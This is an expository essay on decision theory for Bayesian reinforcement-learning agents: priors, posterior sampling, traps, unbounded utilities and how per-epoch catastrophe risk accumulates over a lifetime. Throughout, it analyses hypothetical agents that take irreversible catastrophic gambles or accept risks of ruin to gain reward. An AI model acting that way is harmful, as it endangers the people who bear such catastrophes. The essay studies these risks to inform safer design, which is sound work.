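# Can a Bayesian agent that is unsure how the world works be trusted not to cause a catastrophe?

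## Bayesian agents, epochs and the question of trust

A Bayesian agent is a decision-maker that uses probabilities to represent its uncertainty about how its world works. It gives a weight to each of a set of candidate models of the world, revises the weights as it makes observations, and uses them to choose its actions. Such agents have a long history in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI research concerned with systems that learn from reward, and theorists use an idealised version as a benchmark for good decisions under uncertainty.

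The agent's uncertainty becomes dangerous when some action is irreversible. Its candidate models cannot all be right, and a wrong one may rank a disastrous action above every alternative. To decide whether to trust the agent, we need to know when such a model would determine what it does, and how likely that is over the whole time it operates.

### Hypotheses and Bayes' rule

At each step, the agent takes an action, and its world returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), illustrates this with a robot. The robot's actions drive motors and send data packets, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or a module that checks for a preset goal. The history is the list of all actions, observations and rewards so far.

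A hypothesis, in the technical sense, is a complete model of the environment. For every possible history and every action the agent might take next, it gives the probability of each observation and reward. A single claim such as "the bridge will hold" is therefore not a hypothesis. A hypothesis also includes predictions about actions the agent never takes, and those predictions cause much of the difficulty discussed below.

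The prior is the set of weights that the agent gives its hypotheses before it has seen anything. They add up to 1. Bayes' rule turns them into the posterior, the weights that take the history into account. The agent multiplies each prior weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what actually happened, then divides by the total so that the weights again add up to 1. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, write the rule as

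w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / ξ(h)

where w(ν) is the prior weight of the hypothesis ν, ν(h) is the probability of the history h under ν, and ξ(h) is the average of that probability over all the hypotheses, each counted by its prior weight.

Suppose an agent has two hypotheses about a lever. Under the generous hypothesis, a pull pays out with probability 0.8, and under the stingy one, with probability 0.2. The agent starts with a prior weight of 0.1 on the generous hypothesis and 0.9 on the stingy one. It pulls the lever and gets a payout. Multiplying each prior weight by the probability of a payout gives 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.26, gives posterior weights of about 0.31 and 0.69. After a second payout, the generous hypothesis has the larger weight, about 0.64.

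Each payout multiplies the ratio of the generous hypothesis's weight to the other's by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each failure to pay divides it by 4. An observation that is equally probable under both hypotheses leaves the ratio unchanged, however often it recurs. If something happens that had probability zero under a hypothesis, that hypothesis's weight falls to zero and stays there.

### Policies, values and epochs

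A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does after every possible history. To compare policies the agent needs a single number for a whole future of rewards, and since an endless sum of rewards can be infinite, theorists discount: a reward k steps away counts γᵏ times as much as a reward now, where γ is slightly below 1. The value of a policy under a hypothesis is then the expected size of

(1 − γ) · (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

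The factor (1 − γ) keeps the value between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 at every step gives a value of 1, and a reward of 0 at every step gives a value of 0. With γ = 0.99, the first 459 steps carry 99 per cent of the total weight. Theorists call a stretch like this the effective horizon, because rewards after it add very little to the value.

The agent does not know which hypothesis is true, so it estimates a policy's value by averaging its value under every hypothesis, weighted by the hypothesis's posterior probability. For the lever, a policy of pulling forever is worth 0.31 × 0.8 + 0.69 × 0.2, or about 0.38, after one payout, and about 0.58 after two. An expected-value agent, also called Bayes-optimal in the literature, picks the policy with the highest average. A policy can depend on what earlier actions reveal ("pull a few more times, and give up if nothing comes"), so the average includes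 the benefit of any useful information an action provides. Such an agent therefore experiments without being told to, and stops when it no longer expects the experiments to be worthwhile.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an idealised agent that maximises expected reward. Its hypotheses are all computable environments, and its prior gives exponentially more weight to those that a shorter program can describe. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that no other agent has a higher expected reward under that prior, but no computer can run AIXI.

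An epoch is a stretch of time during which the agent follows one policy before it updates its weights and chooses again. In the design that Leike and colleagues study, an epoch lasts one effective horizon. The agent draws a hypothesis at random from the posterior, follows the best policy for that hypothesis until the horizon is over, and repeats. This is called posterior sampling, and an agent that uses it treats dangerous actions differently from an expected-value agent. An expected-value agent could reconsider at every step, but under this kind of discounting its old plan would still be the best one, so the division into epochs makes little difference to what it does. Epochs are still useful for measuring risk. Per-epoch risk is the probability of catastrophe in one epoch, given that none has happened yet. Lifetime risk is the probability of catastrophe over the whole period of operation.

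### Traps and catastrophes

A trap is a state from which the agent can't reach good outcomes. Much of reinforcement learning theory excludes traps by assuming ergodicity, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) points out that every mistake is recoverable under this assumption. Another common approach divides learning into episodes and lets the agent start afresh after each. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) objects that most methods with theoretical guarantees therefore assume either that no mistake is fatal or that many fatal mistakes during training are acceptable. Neither assumption is tolerable for an agent that controls a spaceship or performs surgery, unless its designers can train it in a simulation that captures everything relevant.

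Kosoy defines a trap in terms of regret, the reward an agent loses compared with a stated better policy (here, the best policy for its actual environment). Once the agent is in a trap, its regret grows in proportion to time. Kosoy's example has two actions. Action a gives a reward of 1 at every step. Action b, taken even once, leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. Swapping the two actions gives a twin environment. An agent that does not know which twin it is in has no safe way to find out, and every algorithm has regret that grows in proportion to time in at least one of them.

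Some standard measures of performance do not capture this kind of loss. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its value approaches the best value available from its current position. In a trap, even the best available value is terrible, so Cohen and colleagues note that a trapped agent is acting optimally by this measure. An agent guaranteed to act optimally "eventually" can therefore still ruin everything first.

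A catastrophe is an outcome so bad and irreversible that nothing gained later makes up for it. It resembles a trap, but a trap is defined by the agent's reward and a catastrophe by what people stand to lose. The reward signal can stay high even after something irreplaceable is gone. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, treat this mismatch as a separate problem, since even a near-optimal policy may pursue a formal objective that only partly matches what its designers wanted. The example below assumes that the reward is right and the catastrophe is a trap, so only the agent's beliefs can be wrong.

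### The running example

In each epoch, an agent chooses between an ordinary action and a gamble. The ordinary action is worth r, a number between 0 and 1, and leaves the agent with the same choice in the next epoch. In the true world, the gamble gives reward 0 forever. But the agent assigns a small weight ε (epsilon) to a false hypothesis under which the gamble gives reward 1 forever.

| | Value in the true world (weight 1 − ε) | Value under the false hypothesis (weight ε) |
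|---|---|---|
| Ordinary action in every epoch | r | r |
| The gamble | 0 | 1 |

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) calls an environment with reward 1 forever "heaven" and one with reward 0 forever "hell". Very short programs can generate both, so an agent whose set of hypotheses is as broad as AIXI's must give both some weight.

The gamble may be the only action that can distinguish the two worlds. Suppose ε starts at 0.01 and the agent takes the ordinary action for a thousand epochs. Both hypotheses assigned the same probability to everything that happened, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged, and ε is still 0.01. Leike and Hutter prove the same effect in a more general setting. They construct a hypothesis that matches the agent's other expectations until the agent departs from a particular policy, and show that its posterior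 weight stays constant for as long as the agent keeps to that policy. If the agent takes the gamble, a single reward of 0 refutes the false hypothesis, but by then the agent is in the trap.

Unlike in Kosoy's twins, where each action is fatal in one of the two environments, the ordinary action here is safe in both, so the agent can avoid the trap forever by never gambling. But if the hypothesis about the gamble had been true, an agent that always declined would have got r when it could have got 1.

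In another respect the example is a hard case, because it assumes a dangerous error with no harmless clues to it. A model that is badly wrong about one action will often be wrong about something harmless too, and everyday experience or a small-scale trial may then expose it in time. How often dangerous errors come with such clues is an empirical question, and the answer will vary by domain.

### Four premises for trust

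The case for trusting a Bayesian agent rests on four premises, which the following sections test in turn.

1. A hypothesis of small weight has little influence on what the agent does.
2. Evidence shrinks that influence before harm is done.
3. The prior and the set of hypotheses are sound.
4. The lifetime risk that remains is acceptable.

Averaging is the main reason to believe that small weights have little influence. An agent that relies only on the model it gives the most weight can be completely wrong. If the agent averages over its models instead, a model with weight 0.01 supplies only a hundredth of the weight in the estimate. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) applies the same reasoning to safety rules: an AI system that weighs several interpretations of a human-written safety specification has some protection against believing an incorrect one.

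Theorems give some support to the hope that evidence will correct a Bayesian agent's beliefs. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) relies on the fact that, if the agent gives the true environment some prior weight, every other hypothesis either comes to agree with the truth in its predictions or loses its weight in the long run. But these predictions concern only what the agent actually does. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* repeatedly makes the point that a Bayesian agent learns the value of its own policy, but generally not the value of actions it never takes. The gamble is such an action until the agent takes it, so a theorem about the long run does not guarantee that evidence will correct the agent before harm is done.

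These two protections partly substitute for each other. If averaging alone keeps the agent away from the gamble, it hardly matters that ε never shrinks. If averaging fails, the agent needs evidence, which in the running example it gets when the catastrophe happens.

Both also take the agent's prior for granted. The prior may be badly wrong, or it may give the true environment no weight at all, in which case, as *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* warns, the agent's predictions may never come to match that environment. Even a well-chosen prior will usually leave some risk. Probability theory can help to estimate that risk, but updating cannot settle whether it is low enough, because that depends on what the catastrophe would destroy and who has to bear it.

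### Ideal agents and real ones

Today's deployed AI systems are at best approximations of the agent described here. Cohen and Hutter concede that, with so few assumptions about the environment, they cannot ensure that computing the posterior is tractable. Researchers have built simplified versions of the ideal agent, including an early example in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), but modern systems were mostly developed in a different way. Genewein and colleagues suggest that pretraining, which trains a very large model to predict internet text, approximates ideal prediction with limited resources. Approximating AIXI would also require explicit planning, and they regard it as an open question how far current agent software, or further training on rewards, provides that. Ebtekar and Cohen are more willing to use AIXI as a mathematical model of advanced AI agents, partly because large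 neural networks are also biased towards simple explanations.

Results about the ideal agent therefore show what perfect reasoning would and would not guarantee, but they apply unevenly to real systems. If an agent that reasons perfectly still takes the gamble, then better reasoning alone will not remove the danger from a system that reasons less well, although that system might avoid the gamble for another reason, such as never considering it. A proof that the ideal agent is safe applies less easily to real systems, because an approximation of that agent can go wrong anywhere, including in the rare, untested situations where a catastrophe could happen.

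## When a hypothesis of small probability decides the action

The influence of a low-weight hypothesis depends on how the agent turns its weights into actions. In the running example, an expected-value agent may take the gamble or refuse it, depending on how well it is doing otherwise. An agent that uses posterior sampling occasionally takes the gamble no matter how well it is doing. An agent that acts on its most probable hypothesis never takes it, but does badly when the improbable hypothesis is that an action is dangerous.

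### Three rules and one gamble

Averaged over the two hypotheses, the ordinary action is worth r and the gamble is worth ε, so an expected-value agent gambles only if ε is greater than r. Delaying the decision doesn't help, because the agent learns nothing about the gamble from the ordinary action. A plan to gamble later is therefore worth between r and ε, which is no more than the better of gambling now and never gambling.

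With ε = 0.01 and r = 0.6, the agent refuses, and it would still refuse if ε were fifty times as large. If a fault in its equipment then cuts its ordinary reward to 0.005, the agent gambles, although it has learned nothing new about the gamble and still thinks it 99 per cent likely to be fatal. If its ordinary reward is exactly 0, it gambles for any ε above zero, because by its own measure it has nothing to lose. Leaving an agent idle therefore does not make it safe if idleness earns no reward. Designers can also use this effect to their advantage by choosing the range of rewards (see "Agents that plan for the worst plausible world").

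At the start of each epoch, an agent that uses posterior sampling draws a hypothesis and acts on it. It draws the false hypothesis with probability ε, and under that hypothesis the gamble is the best action. The agent therefore gambles with probability ε whether r is 0.005 or 0.95, and over many epochs this risk adds up. An agent that acts on its most probable hypothesis ignores the false one as long as ε is below one half.

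Scott Garrabrant, in *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation*, compares three rules of this kind for an agent that cares only about its next reward. In place of "follow the most probable hypothesis", Garrabrant uses plurality, under which the agent adds up, for each action, the weights of all the hypotheses that make it the best action, and takes the action with the largest total. The two rules agree when there are only two hypotheses but can differ when there are more. If the gamble is best under one hypothesis of weight 0.4, and the ordinary action is best under two others of weight 0.3 each, an agent that follows its most probable hypothesis gambles, while one that uses plurality takes the ordinary action.

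Plurality and posterior sampling are closer relatives than they look. Let p be the probability that the agent gambles. Then it does what is best under the false hypothesis with probability p, and what is best under the true one with probability 1 − p. Plurality maximises the ordinary weighted average of these two numbers, εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0 when ε is below one half. Posterior sampling, as Garrabrant points out, maximises their weighted geometric mean:

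p^ε · (1 − p)^(1 − ε)

The logarithm of this is ε log p + (1 − ε) log(1 − p). It peaks where ε/p = (1 − ε)/(1 − p), which gives p = ε. A geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero, so this agent never rules out an action that is best under some hypothesis. This helps it learn but also leads it to take the gamble.

Neither formula contains the size of a reward, so raising the payoff under the false hypothesis from 1 to a billion would make no difference to either agent. Garrabrant considers this the main benefit of plurality over expected value, because it gives some resistance to "Pascal's mugging", in which the promise of an enormous payoff outweighs its tiny probability.

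### Where posterior sampling comes from, and where it fails

The idea behind posterior sampling dates back at least to the 1930s. Thompson (1933), in *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, discusses using even meagre data to guide actions that must be taken before more can be collected. Thompson (1935), in *On the Theory of Apportionment*, considers the choice between two medical treatments. A doctor could use each treatment more often the more likely it is to be the better one, instead of using both equally until the evidence reaches some point and then dropping one entirely.

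*A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning* (Strens, 2000) applied this to agents that act over many steps, with one hypothesis drawn for each trial. Strens argues that keeping to it makes exploration consistent, much as a person tests an idea by acting on it for a while before forming another. This consistency is a risk when the hypothesis favors a harmful plan. If the plan takes fifty steps, an agent that kept switching hypotheses would probably abandon it, but an agent committed to one hypothesis carries it through.

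Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, supplied a guarantee. For an environment with S states and A actions, and episodes of τ steps, the expected regret after T steps grows no faster than

τS √(AT log(SAT))

Apart from the logarithm, this bound grows with the square root of T, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. The proof relies on the sampled environment having the same probability distribution as the true one, given the history, which holds if the true environment was drawn from the agent's prior. Each episode also starts afresh, with rewards between 0 and 1, so the worst possible mistake can lose at most τ in reward. The theorem does not cover the running example, which has no fresh start. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) say in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* that the method is widely used because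 it handles a broad range of problems efficiently, and they also discuss when it is not effective.

Garrabrant's argument for posterior sampling concerns the opposite error to the gamble, which is avoiding a harmless action. Suppose that, under one nearly correct hypothesis, a harmless action gets the agent eaten by wolves. If an agent that uses expected value or plurality gives this hypothesis enough weight, it never takes the action and never finds out that there are no wolves. An agent that uses posterior sampling eventually takes the action and finds out. Each time it takes a wrong action, the hypotheses that led to that action lose weight relative to the truth, on average, and the probability that it acts correctly approaches 1. In the running example, however, this correction happens only after the agent is in the trap.

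A reader's comment on Garrabrant's post describes a different failure of posterior sampling. A suitcase has a six-digit lock. A correct guess earns 10, a wrong guess earns 1, and passing earns 9. The agent cares only about the current turn. Passing is the sensible choice, but it isn't the best action under any of the million hypotheses about the combination, because under each one some guess earns 10, so posterior sampling never passes.

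If we make a wrong guess fatal, an expected-value agent still passes. An agent that uses posterior sampling guesses immediately and dies with probability 0.999999, even though passing scores nearly as high as the best action under every hypothesis it holds. So the risk of only ε per epoch is specific to the running example, where the safe action is also the best one under the probable hypothesis. In general, a posterior sampler's risk can be far larger than the weight of any single strange hypothesis.

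### How large a payoff has to be

So far, the gamble could be worth at most 1. Suppose instead that payoffs come once and can be any size. The ordinary action pays 1. The gamble gains G under a hypothesis of weight ε = 0.001, and otherwise loses L = 1000. An expected-value agent gambles only if

0.001 × G − 0.999 × 1000 > 1

that is, only if G is greater than 1,000,000. When the loss is much larger than the ordinary reward, the required gain is roughly L/ε, so halving the weight doubles it.

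*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that under a prior that favours short descriptions, as AIXI's does, adding 10 bits to a theory's description cuts its prior weight by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1024. A weight of 0.001 therefore corresponds to about ten extra bits. With twenty extra bits, the gain would have to exceed about a billion.

The million may also be spread over many steps. Suppose that under the false hypothesis the gamble brings g immediately and adds g to the ordinary reward at every later step, while in the true world the agent loses 1000 once and then carries on as before. With a discount factor γ, the total gain is worth g/(1 − γ). With the loss fixed at 1000, g must exceed 10,000 for the agent to take the gamble at γ = 0.99, but only 100 at γ = 0.9999 and 1 at γ = 0.999999.

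The problem arises when designers represent a catastrophe as a fixed penalty. A penalty that deters an agent with a horizon of a hundred steps may be too small to deter one with a horizon of a million. The original example avoids this problem because the gain and the loss both last forever, so the threshold does not depend on γ. If a catastrophe would eliminate all future value, the agent's calculation needs to include that entire loss.

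### Payoffs without a limit

If payoffs have no upper limit, an agent cannot safely ignore a hypothesis, however small its probability. Pascal's wager is the classic case. *Introduction to the Analysis of Probabilistic Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) presents it as an ordinary Bayesian decision in which believing in God is the best action even if the posterior probability that God exists is very small, because the reward or punishment is eternal.

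*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (De Blanc, 2007) proves that when an agent considers every computable hypothesis, even a sensible prior fails to give huge payoffs correspondingly tiny weights. The agent has tested some inputs to an unknown function and is considering a new input. It gives positive weight to every computable function that fits the data, and those weights have a computable lower bound.

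In the proof, de Blanc goes through all programs in order and tracks the largest output that any of them has produced so far for the new input. This record grows faster than any computable function, for much the same reason that no program can predict how long every other program will run. From each record-setting program, de Blanc builds a hypothesis that fits all the data and has a payoff at least as large as the record. The weights of these hypotheses can shrink only at a computable rate, so the payoffs grow faster than the weights shrink. Infinitely many hypotheses then each contribute an amount of size 1 or more to the expected utility, so the sum does not converge. For computable utility functions, expected utilities converge if and only if the utility function is bounded.

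*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to agents that interact repeatedly with an environment. If payoffs are unlimited in both directions, every policy's expected utility is undefined, so the agent cannot rank policies. A program that stopped after a finite list of hypotheses would still rank policies, but the ranking could depend on where the list ended.

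A reader's comment on *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* defends unbounded utility on the condition that extreme outcomes are unlikely enough for expected utilities to exist. That position is coherent, but it greatly restricts the prior. De Blanc's agent cannot meet the condition, and meeting it would require excluding some computable worlds or giving up a computable lower bound on their weights. De Blanc also considers a smaller set of hypotheses, but suggests that bounding the utility may be the simplest approach.

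### Reckless or timid

Philosophers have described a similar choice without assuming anything about computability. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. This looks like a bargain, and so does the next swap, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket that gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability below one in 10²¹, and dies that night.

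Anyone who accepts every swap is reckless in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, willing to give up any sure thing for an arbitrarily small chance of something good enough. Anyone who refuses a swap is timid at that point, because they turn down an arbitrarily large increase in a payoff to avoid a tiny drop in its probability. The only alternative is to deny that "better than" is transitive, so that each ticket can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first. *Summary*, Francis's plain-language account of the paper, gives everyday examples. It would be timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because you have a ticket for tomorrow's lottery.

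An expected-value agent is reckless exactly when there is no limit to the value it can assign to outcomes. Given some weak further assumptions, Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless agent prefers any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite payoff. Evidence against the infinite payoff therefore cannot correct the agent unless it brings the probability to exactly zero. They describe a civilisation that could build an excellent finite utopia but instead spends nearly everything on research into infinite payoffs, even as it grows more certain that it will fail.

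Limits on reward prevent this and are standard in the theory of ideal agents. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI to goals other than reward. To guarantee that a best policy exists, they require the utility function to be continuous, which in their setting also makes it bounded. Without continuity, an agent might earn 1 − 1/t by acting at step t and always do better by waiting one more step.

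If all values lie between 0 and 1, a hypothesis of weight ε can reverse a decision in favour of the safe policy only when that policy's advantage, averaged over the agent's other hypotheses, is less than ε/(1 − ε). For ε = 0.001, that is a margin of about 0.001. Hypotheses of small weight therefore decide only close calls, which is the strongest argument for the premise that they have little influence. But a margin that is small on the agent's scale can be the difference between carrying on and permanent ruin, as it is when the agent's ordinary reward is 0.0005.

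Beckstead and Thomas list further problems with such limits. If ten billion years of happy life is already near the top of the scale, making it vastly longer adds little value. An agent with a 50% chance of those years would refuse to extend them to 10⁸⁰ years if doing so also added one second of misery to the other outcome. Limits also don't stop every bet on an improbable hypothesis. In a society that is almost certainly near the maximum already, a large benefit adds almost nothing, so the agent may prefer a policy that helps only a few people, and only if an unlikely conspiracy theory about a terrible past is true.

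For an agent with a modest job, missing out on 10⁸⁰ years of anything is a small sacrifice for safety. The lower end of the value scale is more worrying. In the running example, ruin has value 0 whether it means a wrecked factory or the end of humanity. Near such a floor, the agent may accept a disaster a million times as large to make disaster slightly less likely. Beckstead and Thomas find this kind of timidity especially implausible, and it is also the more dangerous kind in an agent that could cause catastrophes.

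Another way to avoid recklessness is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold, say 0.00001. This rule fails when every outcome is that improbable, as with the million combinations of the suitcase lock. Beckstead and Thomas repair it by disregarding only the best and worst extremes of each option, except to break ties. Even so, the agent can accept a bet with a 0.000011 probability of winning but not one with a probability of 0.00001, and it is hard to see why such a small difference should matter so much. The repaired rule also creates a safety problem, because catastrophes are among the worst extremes that it disregards.

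### False hope and neglected danger

The gamble is a case of false hope, in which a fatal action looks wonderful under a hypothesis of small weight. In the opposite case, neglected danger, an action looks good under the probable hypothesis but is fatal under the improbable one, which is true. Suppose the action is worth 1 under the probable hypothesis, which has weight 1 − ε, and 0 under the improbable one, which has weight ε. Its expected value is 1 − ε, so an expected-value agent takes it whenever ε is less than 1 − r.

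| Rule | False hope (weight ε on "the action pays") | Neglected danger (weight ε on "the action is deadly") |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Acts only if ε > r | Acts only if ε < 1 − r |
| Posterior sampling | Acts with probability ε | Acts with probability 1 − ε |
| Most probable hypothesis (ε below one half) | Never acts | Always acts |

An agent that already earns 0.9 per step will accept almost a 10 per cent chance of permanent ruin to earn 1. If it earns 0.5, it will accept almost 50 per cent. It gives the deadly hypothesis its proper weight and still expects to earn more by taking the risk.

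An example from Wyeth and Hutter shows the same trade-off for an agent that knows how the world works. At each step, the agent can take a reward of 1 safely, or a reward of 2 with a one-half chance that its existence ends. It discounts future reward by half at each step. The safe policy is worth 1 and the risky one 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe policy. The risky policy's value is proportional to its reward, so with any reward above 3, the agent would accept a one-half chance of termination at every step. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a more general construction, in which the optimal policy can lead into a catastrophic state with probability close to 1 if that state is the only way to reach a valuable enough resource.

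An agent that never accepted a small risk of catastrophe could do almost nothing, because in a broad enough set of hypotheses, nearly every action, even walking to the shops, is deadly under at least one. *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) remarks that a careful pessimist would not rely on expected utility, since a very bad outcome remains possible however good the average looks. Taken strictly, this pessimism would have the same result. Many hypotheses that predict disaster are also false, as Garrabrant's wolves illustrate.

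A larger penalty for catastrophe is a more moderate answer. Suppose a one-off risky action gains 10 with probability 0.999 and loses L with probability 0.001, while refusing it earns the ordinary reward of 1. The agent accepts if L is 1,000 and refuses only once L is above 8,990, so its behaviour depends on how bad someone decides the catastrophe is. Making the penalty unlimited would not avoid that decision, because expected utilities fail to converge when losses are unlimited and the agent considers every computable hypothesis, just as they do with unlimited gains.

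Reducing the influence of improbable hypotheses makes an agent less likely to act on a false promise of reward, but it can also make the agent ignore a real danger. If an expected-value agent's rewards are bounded, hypotheses with small weights have little influence unless its options have nearly equal expected value. That is reassuring only if those hypotheses are wrong. To guard against both errors, a decision rule has to let an improbable prediction of harm block an action, but not let an improbable prediction of reward justify one.

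## How the risk of each epoch adds up

In the running example, an agent that uses posterior sampling takes the gamble with probability ε in every epoch. That risk may be tolerable once, but the agent is meant to run for many epochs. Whether the total risk stays small depends on the second premise, that evidence shrinks the influence of the false hypothesis before harm occurs.

### From one epoch to a lifetime

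To survive n epochs, the agent has to survive each of them in turn. If p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are the per-epoch risks, each given survival so far, the lifetime risk is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The lifetime risk is never more than the sum of the per-epoch risks, and it is close to that sum when the sum is small. If every epoch carries the same risk ε, the lifetime risk after n epochs is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, it is 9.5 per cent after 100 epochs and 63 per cent after 1,000. It passes 50 per cent at epoch 693.

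The risk per epoch stays at 0.001 only if the agent learns nothing that bears on the false hypothesis. Suppose we add a harmless indicator light that is always green in the true world but would be green only half the time under the false hypothesis. Each green light then halves the weight of the false hypothesis relative to the truth. The risks in successive epochs are about 0.001, 0.0005, 0.00025 and so on, so the lifetime risk stays below 0.002, or 0.2 per cent, however long the agent runs. About half of that risk falls in the first epoch.

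Suppose the light comes on only in epochs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, …. Each halving takes twice as long as the one before, so the weight in epoch k falls roughly as ε/k. If we take it to be exactly ε/k, the sum of the per-epoch risks is ε times 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so catastrophe is certain in the limit. But the first n terms of that series add up to only about ln n, so the risk reaches one half when ε ln n is about ln 2. With ε = 0.001, that takes about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ epochs. An agent that had gone through one epoch per second since the Big Bang would have run a total risk of about 4 per cent.

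| Weight of the false hypothesis | After 100 epochs | After 1,000 | After 1,000,000 | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.001 | 9.5% | 63% | Almost 100% | 100% |
| Halves every epoch | Just under 0.2% | Just under 0.2% | Just under 0.2% | Just under 0.2% |
| Falls as 0.001/k | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 100% |

So "certain in the limit" can describe an agent that is fairly safe for any period anyone cares about. Assuming that an agent is safe because it eventually stops gambling is a more worrying mistake. If the weight stays at 0.001 for a thousand epochs and then drops to zero, the agent has a 63 per cent chance of being in the trap by the time it stops. Many theorems about exploration concern only the limit (see "Exploring a world with traps, alone or with a mentor"). To calculate a lifetime risk from them, we would also need to know how fast the agent learns.

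The agent's weights on its hypotheses may also never settle. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) studies posterior sampling with a misspecified set of two models and shows that the agent's beliefs sometimes converge on one model and sometimes fluctuate forever. If the fluctuating weight is on a hypothesis that recommends a gamble, the risk compounds much as it does in the first row of the table.

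### Chance drawn afresh and uncertainty settled once

An action can have a 1 per cent chance of killing the agent in two different ways. The agent may face a separate 1 per cent risk each time it takes the action, like a roll of a hundred-sided die, so that taking it a hundred times carries a 63 per cent risk. Or the agent may be unsure which of two worlds it lives in, one where the action always kills and one where it never does, and give the deadly world a probability of 1 per cent. The action then kills the first time or never, so the lifetime risk is 1 per cent even if the agent takes the action a thousand times.

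Strigini and Wright (2014), in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*, prove that these two cases are the extremes. They consider a system, such as a piece of safety software, whose chance of failing at each use is fixed but unknown. If an assessor's average estimate of that chance is q, the probability that the system survives t uses lies between

(1 − q)ᵗ and 1 − q

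The low end applies when the assessor is sure that the chance is exactly q, and the high end when the system either never fails or fails every time. The gap can be large enough to reverse a comparison between two systems. A system known to fail once in 10,000 uses has a 90.5 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 uses. Another system has an average chance of failure of one in 100 per use, but nearly all of that average comes from doubt about whether it works at all, so its chance of surviving 1,000 uses is almost 99 per cent. The second system is almost ten times less likely to fail over the whole period, even though its average chance of failure per use is a hundred times higher. Strigini and Wright mention the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed on its first flight and, with hindsight, had a probability of failure per mission of 1.

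In the running example, whether the gamble is deadly never changes from one epoch to the next. But under posterior sampling, the agent draws a new hypothesis each epoch and acts on it, so every epoch gives it another chance to act on the false hypothesis. If it drew one hypothesis at the start and kept it forever, its lifetime risk would be 0.1 per cent. Practical versions redraw because the agent would otherwise be stuck with its first draw, however much evidence it saw against it.

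The total risk depends partly on how often the agent redraws. The design in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* redraws after each effective horizon, whereas an earlier proposal for general environments redrew at every step. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) shows why waiting can help, using a chain of states with an uncertain reward at the far end, +1 or −1 with equal probability. An agent that redraws at every step has a one-half chance of leaving the chain at each new state, so it would complete ten steps only about once in a thousand attempts, whereas an agent that keeps its draw for the whole episode reaches the end half the time.

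Frequent redrawing protects against long harmful plans. To complete a ten-step gamble, an agent that redrew at every step would have to draw the false hypothesis ten times in a row, which has probability 10⁻³⁰ when ε = 0.001. But if the gamble takes a single step, redrawing more often only increases n. Which effect matters more depends on how many steps a catastrophe takes, and I expect many of the worst actions to be short, such as opening a valve or sending a command.

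An expected-value agent makes no random draw, so it makes the same choice in every epoch as long as its weights and prospects stay the same. In the running example, with r above ε, it never gambles, so its lifetime risk from the gamble is zero. If it does accept an action that has a 1 per cent probability of being dangerous at all, and that estimate is sound, the total risk from the action is at most 1 per cent, however many times the agent repeats it.

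That limit covers one uncertain fact. If the agent keeps finding new actions to try, and each has an independent 1 per cent probability of being deadly, trying a hundred of them carries a 63 per cent risk. If all hundred depend on the same fact, the total is still 1 per cent. The agent will also gamble as soon as an equipment fault cuts its ordinary reward below ε. If such a fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in each epoch, the agent has a 63 per cent chance of having gambled by epoch 10,000, even though it never acts at random.

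### What a safe record is worth

Most dangerous things don't kill every time. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.01 to a world where some action kills with probability 0.01 per use, and 0.99 to a world where the action is harmless. It uses the action 100 times without incident. The probability of such a record in the dangerous world is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.366, and in the harmless world it is 1. Bayes' rule gives the dangerous world a new weight of

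(0.01 × 0.366) / (0.01 × 0.366 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.0037

The probability that the action is dangerous has fallen from 1 per cent to about 0.37 per cent.

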